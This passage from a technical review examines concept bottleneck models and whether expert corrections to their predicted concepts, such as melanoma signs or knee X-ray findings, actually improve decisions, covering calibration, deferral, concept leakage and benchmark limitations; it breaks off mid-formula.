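An accurate model can add almost no value if it repeats what the expert already knows. But for a very rare disease, the doctor's evidence and the model's may together justify treatment when neither would alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports that models with more information that people lacked produced larger improvements over people working alone.

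Amin and colleagues then subtract a behavioural penalty for using the information badly. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person would do better without the model. The same accounting applies to the network check. It is best to ignore the expert's unreliable report, so its value is zero, and entering it as certain brings a penalty of 0.08.

### Letting the model ask for help

An expert cannot check every concept in every case. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) describes a concept bottleneck model that answers when it is confident and abstains otherwise. A person can then confirm selected concepts in the cases left unanswered, which may make the model confident enough to answer.

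The developer chooses a number τ between 0 and 0.5. The model answers "benign" if the predicted risk is below τ, answers "melanoma" if the predicted risk is above 1 − τ, and otherwise abstains. The predicted risks are calibrated if 90% of the lesions given a risk of 0.90 are melanomas, and likewise at every other value. If they are calibrated, the model will be right on a fraction of at least 1 − τ of the cases it answers, which is 85% when τ is 0.15.

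This requires a risk that reflects uncertainty about the concepts. The figure of 0.27 in the mole example does not, because it treats streaks as definitely absent despite a 30% chance that the model missed them. Joren and colleagues instead average the task predictor's output over every combination of concept values, weighted by its probability. With the veil taken as certain, there are four combinations:

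| Streaks | Network | Probability | Risk of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 0.665 | 0.27 |
| Present | Absent | 0.285 | 0.88 |
| Absent | Present | 0.035 | 0.62 |
| Present | Present | 0.015 | 0.97 |

The weighted average is 0.47. If a missed melanoma is twice as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is 0.33, so averaging alone would reverse the decision without any checking.

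At τ = 0.15, the model abstains on this lesion and refers it to the dermatologist. If she confirms streaks, the predicted risk rises to 0.89 and the model predicts melanoma. If she finds none, the predicted risk falls to 0.29, the model still abstains, and she has to decide the case herself.

To choose which concept to confirm, Joren and colleagues calculate how much the risk is likely to move:

q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)²,

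where q is the probability that the concept is present, and r₁ and r₀ are the risks if she finds it present or absent. They also call this quantity "gain", but it measures the variance of the prediction and involves no comparison with a black box. It comes to 0.075 for streaks and 0.004 for the network. The program requests the highest-scoring checks until it has spent a fixed budget, and a developer can charge more for concepts that take longer to confirm.

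Joren and colleagues tested the method on 616 skin images with 17 concepts. At τ = 0.10, an ordinary CBM answered none of the test cases. Averaging over uncertain concepts raised its coverage, the share of cases it answered, to 14%. With a confirmation budget of 20%, selecting concepts by this rule raised coverage to 73%, compared with only 9% when randomly chosen concepts were confirmed in the ordinary CBM. However, the confirmations came from the dataset's labels. Joren and colleagues restrict the method to concepts that experts can identify correctly, and the disagreement among the five dermatologists suggests that few signs of melanoma meet that condition.

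Coverage also ignores the work of confirming concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues subtract it:

WorkSaved = Pr(the model answers) − average of (concepts checked ÷ all concepts).

They tested this on completed Sudoku boards, which a CBM judged valid or invalid from 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The model had to be right on 99% of the boards it answered. With no human help, it answered 79.8% of all boards. Having a person check up to three concepts on each remaining board raised coverage to 84.0% and WorkSaved to 81.9%. Checking every concept raised coverage to 88.5% but cut WorkSaved to 74.5%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between training runs. With blurrier images, where the model answered only 58.8% of boards unaided, a well-chosen limit on checks added about 12 points of WorkSaved.

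WorkSaved suits Sudoku because reviewing a whole board takes exactly 27 checks. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma faster than she can assess 17 separate signs, in which case WorkSaved would overstate how much work the model saves her.

### Assumptions that often fail

All these calculations need calibrated concept encoders, and small errors in their probabilities matter. If the true chance that the model missed streaks is 10% instead of 30%, a dermatologist who misreads them 20% of the time lowers expected accuracy by 2 percentage points when she checks. Her check is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about 13%. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) observes that researchers typically evaluate uncertainty methods on the final prediction, which leaves the concept probabilities untested. In examples from *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in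 Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025), a CBM designed to represent uncertainty often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were visibly unclear in the image.

Even a correct probability of 0.30 can have two causes. The encoder may have seen too few examples of streaks, in which case an expert might spot them at once, or the image may be ambiguous, in which case she may be no surer than the model. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) estimate these two kinds of uncertainty separately in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. They recommend collecting more data for the first kind and sending the second to human review. Human review makes sense here if a person ought to take responsibility for ambiguous cases, but it looks doubtful as a way of correcting concepts, because a single expert is most likely to misread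 the images on which annotators disagree.

The worked example also assumes that the expert is equally likely to err whether the model is right or wrong. But she and the encoder work from the same picture, and both may miss faint streaks. If she misses half of the streaks that the model missed, and still sees nonexistent ones 20% of the time, the value of her check falls from 0.12 to 0.05. Skirzyński and colleagues found a large effect of this kind with the robots. Their simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections gave 42% of the benefit of perfect corrections, while the language model's gave only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees. That concept needed correcting most often, and the language model did no better than guessing on it.

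People may also mistake an AI's agreement for independent confirmation. In Amin and colleagues' example, a physician fails to realise that an AI recommendation already reflects a test result and counts the result twice. In their mathematical model, when the AI and the human share a moderate amount of information, a weak AI worsens the decisions of someone who makes this mistake, and only a sufficiently capable AI improves them. When the two share most of their information, using the AI as an assistant is never the best option for that person.

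Finally, the task predictor has to weigh each concept correctly. If it gave streaks a weight of 0.9 instead of 3, correctly entering them would leave the mole's log-odds at −0.1 and the call benign. Too high a weight is more dangerous. Suppose the predictor reports a risk of 0.88 for lesions with streaks and a veil when the true figure is 0.60. The dermatologist's imperfect check then lowers accuracy by 0.02, although the gain calculated from the model's own risk estimates is still 0.12.

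Standard accuracy tests may not reveal a bad weight. Skirzyński and colleagues prevented the robot model from giving knees a negative weight, as a developer might on mistaken expert advice, and this effectively removed knees from the calculation. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and before any corrections the restricted model did better on test robots than the original. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the original.

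## Simulated corrections on benchmark data

A model's final answers often improve substantially when a program simulates an expert by correcting the model's concepts with values from the dataset. The gains shrink, and sometimes become losses, when the simulated expert makes mistakes or when a machine has chosen or labelled the concepts.

### The original knee and bird results

Koh and colleagues ran simulations of this kind on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The knee data consist of 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 people. The program corrected the ten findings in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had improved the grades most in a separate group of patients. Correcting two findings reduced the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

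The bird data consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The 112 concepts form 28 groups, such as wing colour, and the program corrected a whole group at once, because a person who sees that a wing is red also knows that it isn't black. Accuracy again rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups. It picked groups at random, so many of its corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird shown.

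Before any corrections, the CBMs matched or slightly beat an ordinary neural network on knees but did worse on birds:

| Model | Knee error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained CBM | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequentially trained CBM | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Jointly trained CBM | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The independently trained CBM, whose predictor had learned from recorded concept values, benefited most from corrections on both datasets. A developer who compared the models only before correction would probably choose the jointly trained one and lose some of the benefit of an expert's corrections.

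Other design choices also affected how much corrections helped. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts a hundredth of their usual weight in joint training, corrections slightly increased the knee model's error. In the joint bird model, giving the predictor probabilities instead of unbounded scores raised the initial error from 19.9% to 22.4% but made corrections more effective. Replacing the knee model's small neural predictor with a linear one barely changed its initial accuracy, but corrections then helped less. Koh and colleagues could not explain this result, which is a problem for anyone who prefers linear predictors because their weights are easy to read.

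In both datasets, some of the "correct" concept values come from the answer. Radiologists recorded bone spurs and hardened bone only for people who had an overall grade of at least 2, on the original scale of 0 to 4, in either knee at any visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. Those people's knees all have the lowest grade on the shortened scale that the model predicts, so the zeros come from the grade, not from an inspection of the X-ray.

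The people who labelled the bird photographs were not bird experts and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the features recorded for most photographs of that species. To supply a "correct" wing colour, the program had to look up the species, which is what the model is meant to predict. An expert who has only the image would probably improve either model less than the program did.

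Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic because they depend on experts never misidentifying a concept. They saw the knee results as a hint that a radiologist and the model together might outperform either alone, since most of the corrections came from a single radiologist's readings. But they added that showing this definitively "would require more careful human studies".

### Choosing which concepts to check

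An expert who checks concepts in random order spends much of her time on values that are already right or that have no effect on the answer. A simple alternative is to start with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that this rule clearly outperformed random order. Even so, their bird model needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to improve from about 68% to 90% accuracy.

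Shin and colleagues also tested rules based on how much a concept affects the answer. One of them, expected change in target prediction, computes the answer with the concept present and with it absent. It then averages how far the two results are from the current answer, weighted by the concept's predicted probability.

*Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to bird photographs that its system had flagged as likely to be misclassified. Correcting ten groups of concepts gave about 60% of the greatest possible improvement, and corrections beyond the 19th group added little. The paper also describes *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan and colleagues, 2023), which takes into account the effort each correction requires. Such a rule could place a quick look at wing colour before a slow measurement of the beak, even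 if the beak were slightly more informative.

All these rules rely on the model's own probabilities, so they tend to miss confident mistakes. If the model wrongly gives a concept a probability of 0.99, the program will treat it as nearly certain and may never send it to the expert to check.

### Getting more out of each correction

Corrections can lower a model's accuracy if nothing in its training prepared it to use them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy in *Learning to Receive Help*. As Singhi and colleagues describe it, a program corrects concepts during training, and the developer minimises a weighted average of the errors before and after:

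(E₀ + γᵀ × E₁) / (1 + γᵀ).

E₀ is the answer's error before correction, E₁ is the error after T corrections, and γ is a number of at least 1 that the developer chooses. If γ is 1.1 and the program makes ten corrections, the error after correction counts about 2.6 times as much as the error before it. Another term trains the model to pick informative concepts for correction. Singhi and colleagues report that this method outperformed all earlier ones when a program supplied the corrections.

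The method uses concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model mixes the lists according to the concept's predicted probability, and after a correction it uses only the list that matches the corrected value. But it computes both lists from the image, so the predictor still receives image information that the expert cannot read or change.

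In an ordinary CBM, correcting one concept doesn't change the others, even those that usually occur with it. For example, a bird with white wings is more likely to have a white belly. Singhi and colleagues trained a small neural network to make such inferences. After each correction, the network takes all the concept values and predicts the uncorrected ones again. The program then restores the expert's entries, so that the network cannot overwrite them, and uses the new probabilities to choose the next concept to check.

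With this addition, the bird model reached its maximum accuracy of about 94% after 16 corrections instead of 24. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, a model reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. Concept predictions improved less on photographs of celebrities, where the ordinary CBM was right less than 38% of the time even with all eight concepts correct.

Bird concepts are unusually easy to infer from one another, because every member of a species has the same recorded values. Patients vary more, so after a radiologist corrected the value for joint space, the network might wrongly infer bone spurs. If the correction itself was mistaken, the network could spread the error to related concepts. Singhi and colleagues trained and tested the network only with correct values.

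Steinmann and colleagues instead reuse corrections on later images. Their system stores a numerical summary of each image the model failed on, along with the correction. When the summary of a new image is close enough to a stored one, the system applies the stored correction without asking anyone.

They tested this by storing corrections for the original bird photographs and then running the system on distorted copies, some blurred or with altered colours. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1% overall, and from 5.0% to 88.7% on the images for which the system found a match. Training the ordinary model further on the corrected images gave a higher overall accuracy of 74.7%. However, a stored correction is easier to undo, because a person can find and delete it if it turns out to be wrong.

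A distorted copy still shows the same bird, so the old correction remains valid. But two patients' X-rays can look alike when only one patient has a bone spur, so the system could copy a correction that is wrong for the new patient.

The stored mistakes can also help decide which images a person should review. On ordinary bird photographs, this worked about as well as flagging answers to which the model gave a low probability. Steinmann and colleagues then trained a model on photographs with a coloured patch that revealed the species, and tested it on photographs without the patch. When the stored mistakes were used for ranking, a random error had an 85% chance of being ranked as more suspicious than a random correct answer, compared with 77% when the model's probabilities were used. Both methods had access to a few examples without the patch.

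### Correctors who make mistakes

A program that copies values from the dataset never misreads an image, as a person might. Researchers can simulate such mistakes using the bird annotators' certainty ratings for each feature. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) follows *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins and colleagues, 2023) in using these ratings to randomly generate simulated human answers. It uses the answers to test a model that learns when to hand a question to a person.

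In this model, each concept predictor can output "defer" as well as "present" or "absent", and the task predictor can also defer. The training objective starts from a penalty for every concept and for the final answer:

- If the model answers, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
- If the model defers, the penalty is d, the cost of asking, plus 1 if the person's answer is wrong.

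Deferring a question therefore lowers the expected penalty when

chance that the model is wrong > d + chance that the person is wrong.

Suppose a dermatologist misreads streaks 20% of the time and a model has a 30% chance of having missed them. If the penalty d is 0.05, the model should ask her, because 0.30 is more than 0.20 + 0.05. If d is 0.15, it should keep its own answer. The penalty doesn't depend on how much a concept affects the diagnosis, so the model may ask about one that makes no difference to the patient.

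The total penalty is too hard to minimise directly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smoother function and prove that, under certain conditions, minimising it also minimises the penalty. The function rewards the model for answering correctly and for deferring when the expert's recorded answer was correct. The developer therefore needs a record of the expert's answers, including mistakes, before training starts.

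The results depended on how reliable the person was. On artificial data with a person who was always right, the model deferred every final answer when the penalty for asking, d, was close to zero, so its perfect accuracy came entirely from the person. As d rose, the model gave more of the final answers itself, 30% at d = 0.05 and 83% at d = 0.15, and accuracy fell towards that of an ordinary CBM.

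Pugnana and colleagues also used small photographs, with final answers from real people and simulated concept answers that were always right. The concepts could not distinguish a deer from a cat, so even perfect concept values would sometimes be insufficient to determine the final answer. When deferring carried no penalty, a model that could defer both concepts and final answers was right 98.4% of the time and still gave 82% of the final answers itself. Accuracy was 90.7% when the model could defer only concepts and 91.9% when it could defer only final answers.

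On the bird photographs, the simulated person made mistakes about concepts but always knew the species. In this setting, asking about concepts was no better than asking only for the species. Learned deferral can direct questions away from an unreliable expert, but it cannot make the expert's corrections more accurate.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared perfect and fallible correctors on their fictional robots, using an ordinary CBM and three newer designs. CEM is the concept embedding model. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution, and ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together. All four used the concepts in the true rule, and the corrector could change as many concepts as necessary:

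| Model | No corrections | Perfect corrector | Expert right about each concept 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 85.4% |

With perfect corrections, all four designs scored above the black box's 88%, but none did when the fallible expert could correct every concept. ProbCBM and ECBM scored lower with her help than without it.

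Skirzyński and colleagues also confirmed that their language model helped so much less than the simulated expert because of errors about knees. When they swapped the two correctors' answers about knees and left the other answers unchanged, the language model became more useful than the simulated expert.

### What the standard datasets leave out

The evidence for corrections comes largely from a few datasets. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed the datasets used in 123 papers published since 2020. Of these papers, 72 used the birds, 22 the animals and 21 the celebrity faces, while only six used the knee X-rays. Each of the ten most popular datasets had at least one of four problems: errors or uncertainty in the concept labels, missing values, subjective concepts, or a task in which correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose. The birds, animals and faces all have the last problem. The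 five medical datasets among the ten do not, but the smallest has only 200 images.

Real datasets also make it hard to tell why a model failed, because nobody knows the true rule or whether the list of concepts is complete. With the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues could remove a relevant concept and observe the effect. CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM all pass some image information to the predictor beyond the named concepts, so in principle they could make up for a missing one. But when the list did not cover the feet that appeared only in the test set, none of them outperformed the black box, even with perfect corrections. CEM's internal values did contain the missing information, since a separate program trained on robots with the new feet could read the shape of the feet from those values with 99% accuracy. The predictor could not use this information because it had learned only from familiar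 feet.

Many developers avoid the cost of annotation by having a machine choose or label the concepts. On the robot data, perfect corrections to such concepts lowered the ordinary CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6% when a model that matches images with text had labelled them, and from 72.7% to 64.1% when a language model had chosen them.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues gave the models their own concept predictions back, rounded to 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.62, for example, became 1, so the concept still counted as present. Accuracy fell by about as much as it had with the correct values. The predictor must have been using information in the unrounded numbers beyond whether the concept was present, which is called concept leakage. An expert who corrects such a model can lower its accuracy even when she is right about every concept. Corrections also lowered accuracy on two real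 datasets.

CBMs did best on the Sudoku benchmark. The ordinary CBM answered 79.8% of boards at the required accuracy without help, while the black box answered only 2.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the CBM has an easier task because it learns to detect each of the 27 concepts separately from the rule that combines them.

But small error rates add up when an answer depends on so many concepts. If each concept has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 24% of boards will have at least one error, and at 3%, 56% will. Blurring the images made each concept detector only a few percentage points less accurate, but it raised the share of boards with an error from a quarter to more than half.

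With sharp images, three of the four designs still abstained on 38% to 49% of the boards they had first referred to a person, even after a program had verified every concept. Their predictors still had low confidence on boards that broke only a few rules. Skirzyński and colleagues expect such failures to recur in real tasks with the same structure, but warn that the accuracies may be too optimistic.

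### Different edits that researchers call interventions

Some simulated interventions change the image rather than replace a wrong concept value with the right one. Skirzyński and colleagues include, for example, digitally enhancing faint dots on the skin until the model detects them. This could help someone explore how a model behaves, but a doctor altering a patient's image to get a different diagnosis is very different from a doctor correcting a finding.

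*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of correcting a classification by deleting a concept. The model gives concept scores to the image and to the name of each possible class, then picks the class whose scores best match the image's. It classified one photograph as a barbershop, mainly because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", although the photograph showed no such sign. The researchers corrected the classification by setting that concept to zero in the scores for the class "barbershop". The image's score for the sign was still wrong, but it no longer counted as evidence of a barbershop. If a developer kept the edit, it would also apply to photographs of real barbershops with signs.

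Their main test adds evidence instead. For each test image, a program adds a fixed amount to the score of every concept labelled as present, then reruns the classification. It does not lower the scores of absent concepts, so it cannot directly correct cases where the model detects a concept that isn't there. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and from 76.5% to 83.2% on the bird images.

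The size of these gains depends on how the labels were produced. Shi and colleagues labelled their training images with an object detector that searched each image only for concepts listed for its correct class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, the program was strengthening concepts that already indicated the correct class. A person could make the same corrections only by knowing the class in advance, and would then not need the model.

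Shi and colleagues also shuffled the labels among the concepts, and accuracy fell to 81.1% on ImageNet and 53.5% on the birds. The drop shows that the gains depended on strengthening the right concepts, but it doesn't show whether those concepts revealed the correct answer, because shuffling would also remove that information.

Even with the correct labels, the edits made 2.7% of the initially correct predictions on ImageNet wrong, and 9.9% of those on the bird dataset. The published percentages imply that the program corrected about 830 bird predictions and made about 440 correct ones wrong. Stronger edits did considerably more damage. A doctor who confirmed findings that were present would probably not expect a correct diagnosis to change, and she could not tell from the overall rise in accuracy that it might.

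## Tests of whether a model's concepts mean what their names say

A concept can fail to match its name in several ways. One is concept leakage, the extra information in concept values that made even perfect corrections harmful to some of the robot models. Researchers have tested for this and other faults, which differ in how easily an expert could notice them on screen and in how her correction would affect the answer.

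### A "streaks" value that encodes the diagnosis

Take an invented batch of lesions that all have streaks, half of them melanomas. A jointly trained encoder gives the melanomas a streaks value of 0.62 and the benign lesions 0.58. Both round to "present", so the encoder is right about streaks every time. The predictor then computes

log-odds of melanoma = 100 × (streaks − 0.60).

The model's score is 2 for a melanoma (a risk of 0.88) and −2 for a benign lesion (a risk of 0.12). It diagnoses every lesion correctly, although the presence of streaks does not distinguish melanomas from benign lesions.

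Suppose a dermatologist sees the streaks in a benign lesion and confirms them by setting the value to 1. The log-odds jump to 40, and the model becomes almost certain of melanoma. If she confirms streaks across the batch, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% even though every entry is correct, because setting each value to 1 erases the decimals that encoded the diagnosis.

The screen would give her little warning. In the experiments by Bogani and colleagues, the display showed a blue box for a concept the model detected and a grey box for one it didn't, so 0.62 and 0.58 would look identical. Showing the decimals might not help either, because she would probably read 0.58 as slightly more doubt about the streaks.

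Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the model's predicted value and H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the invented batch, knowing that streaks are present leaves an even chance of melanoma, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the decimals as well leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also count information about other concepts, as when the streaks value reveals whether the lesion has a veil. Real concept values vary continuously, so researchers can only estimate these quantities.

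High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a value can predict its concept well and still encode other information. They propose adding a training penalty for information in the value that is irrelevant to its concept.

### Tests that exposed leakage

One way to detect leakage is to give a model concepts whose true values carry no information about the answer. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all images of 4s and 5s, so both concepts were always false and a predictor given the true values could only guess. They also trained the encoder before the predictor, so training did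 not reward the encoder for encoding the answer. The model was still right 69% of the time, because the predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how closely it resembles one, and that resemblance helps to separate odd digits from even ones.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible images and counted a concept as "present" on one side of each boundary. With 100 such concepts, a predictor that received probabilities classified images as odd or even with 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for one that received only yes-or-no values. Even yes-or-no values can therefore carry more information than the concepts' names suggest.

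Leakage grows when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their tests, the model had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of them. The true signs of those two numbers determine the answer in half of cases and leave even odds in the rest, so no predictor could exceed 75% accuracy from them alone. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept values also helped to predict the sign of the third number, although the three numbers were independent.

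The same problem can mislead someone who reads the predictor's weights, even if they don't correct any concept values. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model in which the value for "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease. A doctor might conclude that tremors and the disease are correlated in the data, when the prediction relies on other information encoded in that value.

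Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage in the knee model by reducing it to a single concept. They trained a separate model for each of the ten findings and compared it with a predictor that received the recorded value of the same finding:

| Source of the single concept value | Error across the ten findings, in grades |
|---|---|
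| Recorded value | 0.59–0.80 |
| Independently trained encoder | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequentially trained encoder | 0.56–0.76 |
| Jointly trained encoder | 0.44–0.50 |

One jointly trained concept value did almost as well as all ten together, which had an error of 0.42. A radiologist would see a number labelled "bone spur" that was mostly an estimate of the overall grade. Replacing it with a correct reading of the spur would remove most of the model's information about the knee.

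Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested what happens when a program supplies correct concepts to a model that leaks. One task was to predict a hospital early-warning score, which adds points for abnormal vital signs, such as three for severely low blood pressure and one for a mild fever. They derived the concepts from the same vital signs, so a nurse with the true concepts and the list of points could calculate the score exactly. Sequentially and jointly trained models still got scores wrong after the program had entered every concept correctly.

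On the bird photographs, Havasi and colleagues compared these "soft" models, whose predictors receive probabilities, with "hard" models, whose predictors receive only "present" or "absent":

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, jointly trained, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, independently trained | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, predicting each concept from the image and earlier concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

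The jointly trained model identified the species more often than any other model in the table, but it almost never got all 112 concepts right. Although that is a strict standard, someone who checked the concepts carefully would find at least one error in nearly every photograph. The hard models' larger predictors may explain part of their accuracy on species, but not their accuracy on concepts.

### Removing leakage and what it costs

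Passing only "present" or "absent" to the predictor, instead of probabilities, removes the decimals that can leak extra information. But the predictor then has no useful measure of uncertainty, and it cannot make up for missing concepts. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues try to keep the probabilities without the leakage by using Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and combines the results.

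Havasi and colleagues kept the hard concepts and made two additions. The first, used in the last model in the table, lets the model learn that fur and scales do not occur together. The second is a side-channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns in order to represent what the named concepts leave out. When part of the concept list was removed, the side-channel brought accuracy back to the level of a leaky model.

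Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that a side-channel sacrifices both interpretability and the ability to intervene. Havasi and colleagues' results support only the objection about interpretability. On the hospital data, corrections worked as well with a side-channel and a partial list of concepts as with the full list. On the bird data, corrections were less effective when the model had only one or two groups of concepts, but they quickly caught up as groups were added. But an expert cannot read the side-channel's unnamed values, so she cannot check everything behind the answer.

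### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

A concept value can come from the wrong evidence even when it contains no information about the diagnosis. Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to see which pixels affected each bird concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with joint training and also with independent training, which keeps the answer out of the encoder's training. However, heat maps are post-hoc explanations with their own faults, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods may be poorly suited to concepts.

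Changing the image and watching the concept value gives more direct evidence. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels from which someone could determine it. A concept respects locality if changes elsewhere leave its value alone. They used three tests:

- **Adversarial change:** search for the change outside the region that moves the concept value most.
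- **Substitution:** swap the image for a real one in which the concept has the same true value, and record the largest difference in the prediction.
- **Masking:** cover the region of an unrelated concept, which should have no effect, and compare this with covering the concept's own region.

Raman and colleagues found that many concept models in practical use fail to respect locality, even on data without misleading patterns. The encoders could not always distinguish between different concepts. The adversarial test can produce unrealistic images, as Raman and colleagues recognise. Substitution uses real images, but two birds with striped wings also differ within the wing, so differences outside the wing may not be what changed the prediction. Masking is the easiest test to interpret and the most practical for a hospital. Its engineers could cover the inner side of a knee image and check whether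 the value for a bone spur on the outer side changed.

Suppose that value does move, because the encoder partly infers spurs from a narrowed joint space. The radiologist sees "narrowing: present" and "outer spur: present" and takes them for two pieces of evidence, though both come from the same pixels. Narrowing and spurs often occur together, so she would notice nothing wrong on most patients, and the fault shows only on a knee that has one without the other. If she marks a false spur as absent on such a knee, an independently trained predictor should respond properly, but the encoder will make the same mistake on the next one.

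### Right answers from wrongly learned concepts

A model can also reach correct answers through concepts that don't have their intended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) calls these solutions reasoning shortcuts and studies them in systems that apply known rules to learned concepts. A shortcut can satisfy the training objective as well as the intended meanings do, so more training on the same answers will not remove it.

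For example, suppose a fixed rule refers a patient if a lesion has streaks or a blue-white veil, and the developer trains the encoder only on whether each referral is right. An encoder that labels veils as "streaks" and streaks as "veil" will produce the same referrals as a correct one, so no test of the final answers could distinguish them.

A dermatologist looking at a lesion with a veil but no streaks could recognise both errors in the model's output, "streaks: present, veil: absent". If she corrects both, the referral stands. If she corrects only the streaks, her correction is accurate, but both signs are now marked absent and the model withdraws a correct referral.

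Concept labels discourage this shortcut, because a swapped encoder would be wrong about every labelled lesion that has only one of the signs. They help less if the two signs nearly always occur together in the training data. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato (2022) reports that existing concept models fail to learn concepts with their intended meaning, and proposes judging interpretability by how well a model's internal values align with the process that generated the data. That standard is easiest to apply to artificial data, where the researcher knows the process.

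### Concept labels from other models

Many developers use a vision-language model, which matches images with text, to label the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole et al., 2026) reports that on some tasks these labels differ considerably from experts' labels, and that a concept's accuracy is a poor guide to other aspects of its quality.

Suppose the labelling model marks "streaks" on any dark lesion. A CBM trained on those labels learns to detect darkness, and its predictor learns how strongly darkness indicates melanoma. The developer tests the concept against more labels from the same source and finds it highly accurate. The dermatologist then sees "streaks: present" beside a dark lesion that has none. She would notice the error if she looked, but she would probably take it for an ordinary mistake unless she saw several. If she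 correctly changes "streaks" to absent on a dark melanoma, the model treats the lesion as light and lowers its estimate of the risk. Errors of this kind, alongside the leakage that Skirzyński and colleagues found, could partly explain why perfect corrections worsened results on their machine-labelled robot data.

Other developers let a model learn its own concepts and name them afterwards. A common method picks the phrase that best matches the images in which the concept is strongest. According to Stammer and colleagues, this method tends to miss the exact boundaries of a concept and the examples that contradict its name. A concept named "red wing" might respond to any red object, or to wings of that shape in any colour. Newer methods test a name by generating or editing images, for instance changing the colour but keeping the shape. These tests are manageable for a few dozen concepts but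 take too long for thousands.

### Prototypes that look alike only to the model

A part-prototype model measures how similar two image patches are by comparing numerical summaries of them, which can be close even when the patches look different to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* with two experiments on a well-known bird classifier of this type. Deliberately crafted noise distorted the classifier's comparisons, and so did the faint artefacts that ordinary JPEG compression leaves in a photograph.

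A dermatologist would reject a match between clear skin and a tumour. A plausible match is harder to judge, because the model may treat two brown patches as similar for their colour, their texture or the compression of the image file, and the screen does not show which. Even when she is sure that the match is wrong, she can only disregard the answer or ask the developer to remove the prototype for all future patients. Finding out how clinicians use these comparisons in practice requires experiments.

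### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Leakage may do no visible harm until a model is given images unlike those it was trained on. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in models, such as concept embedding models, whose concept values still include information from the image after a correction. When the image is unfamiliar, that remaining information can be badly wrong.

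An invented predictor shows the effect:

log-odds of melanoma = −1 + 3 × streaks + r,

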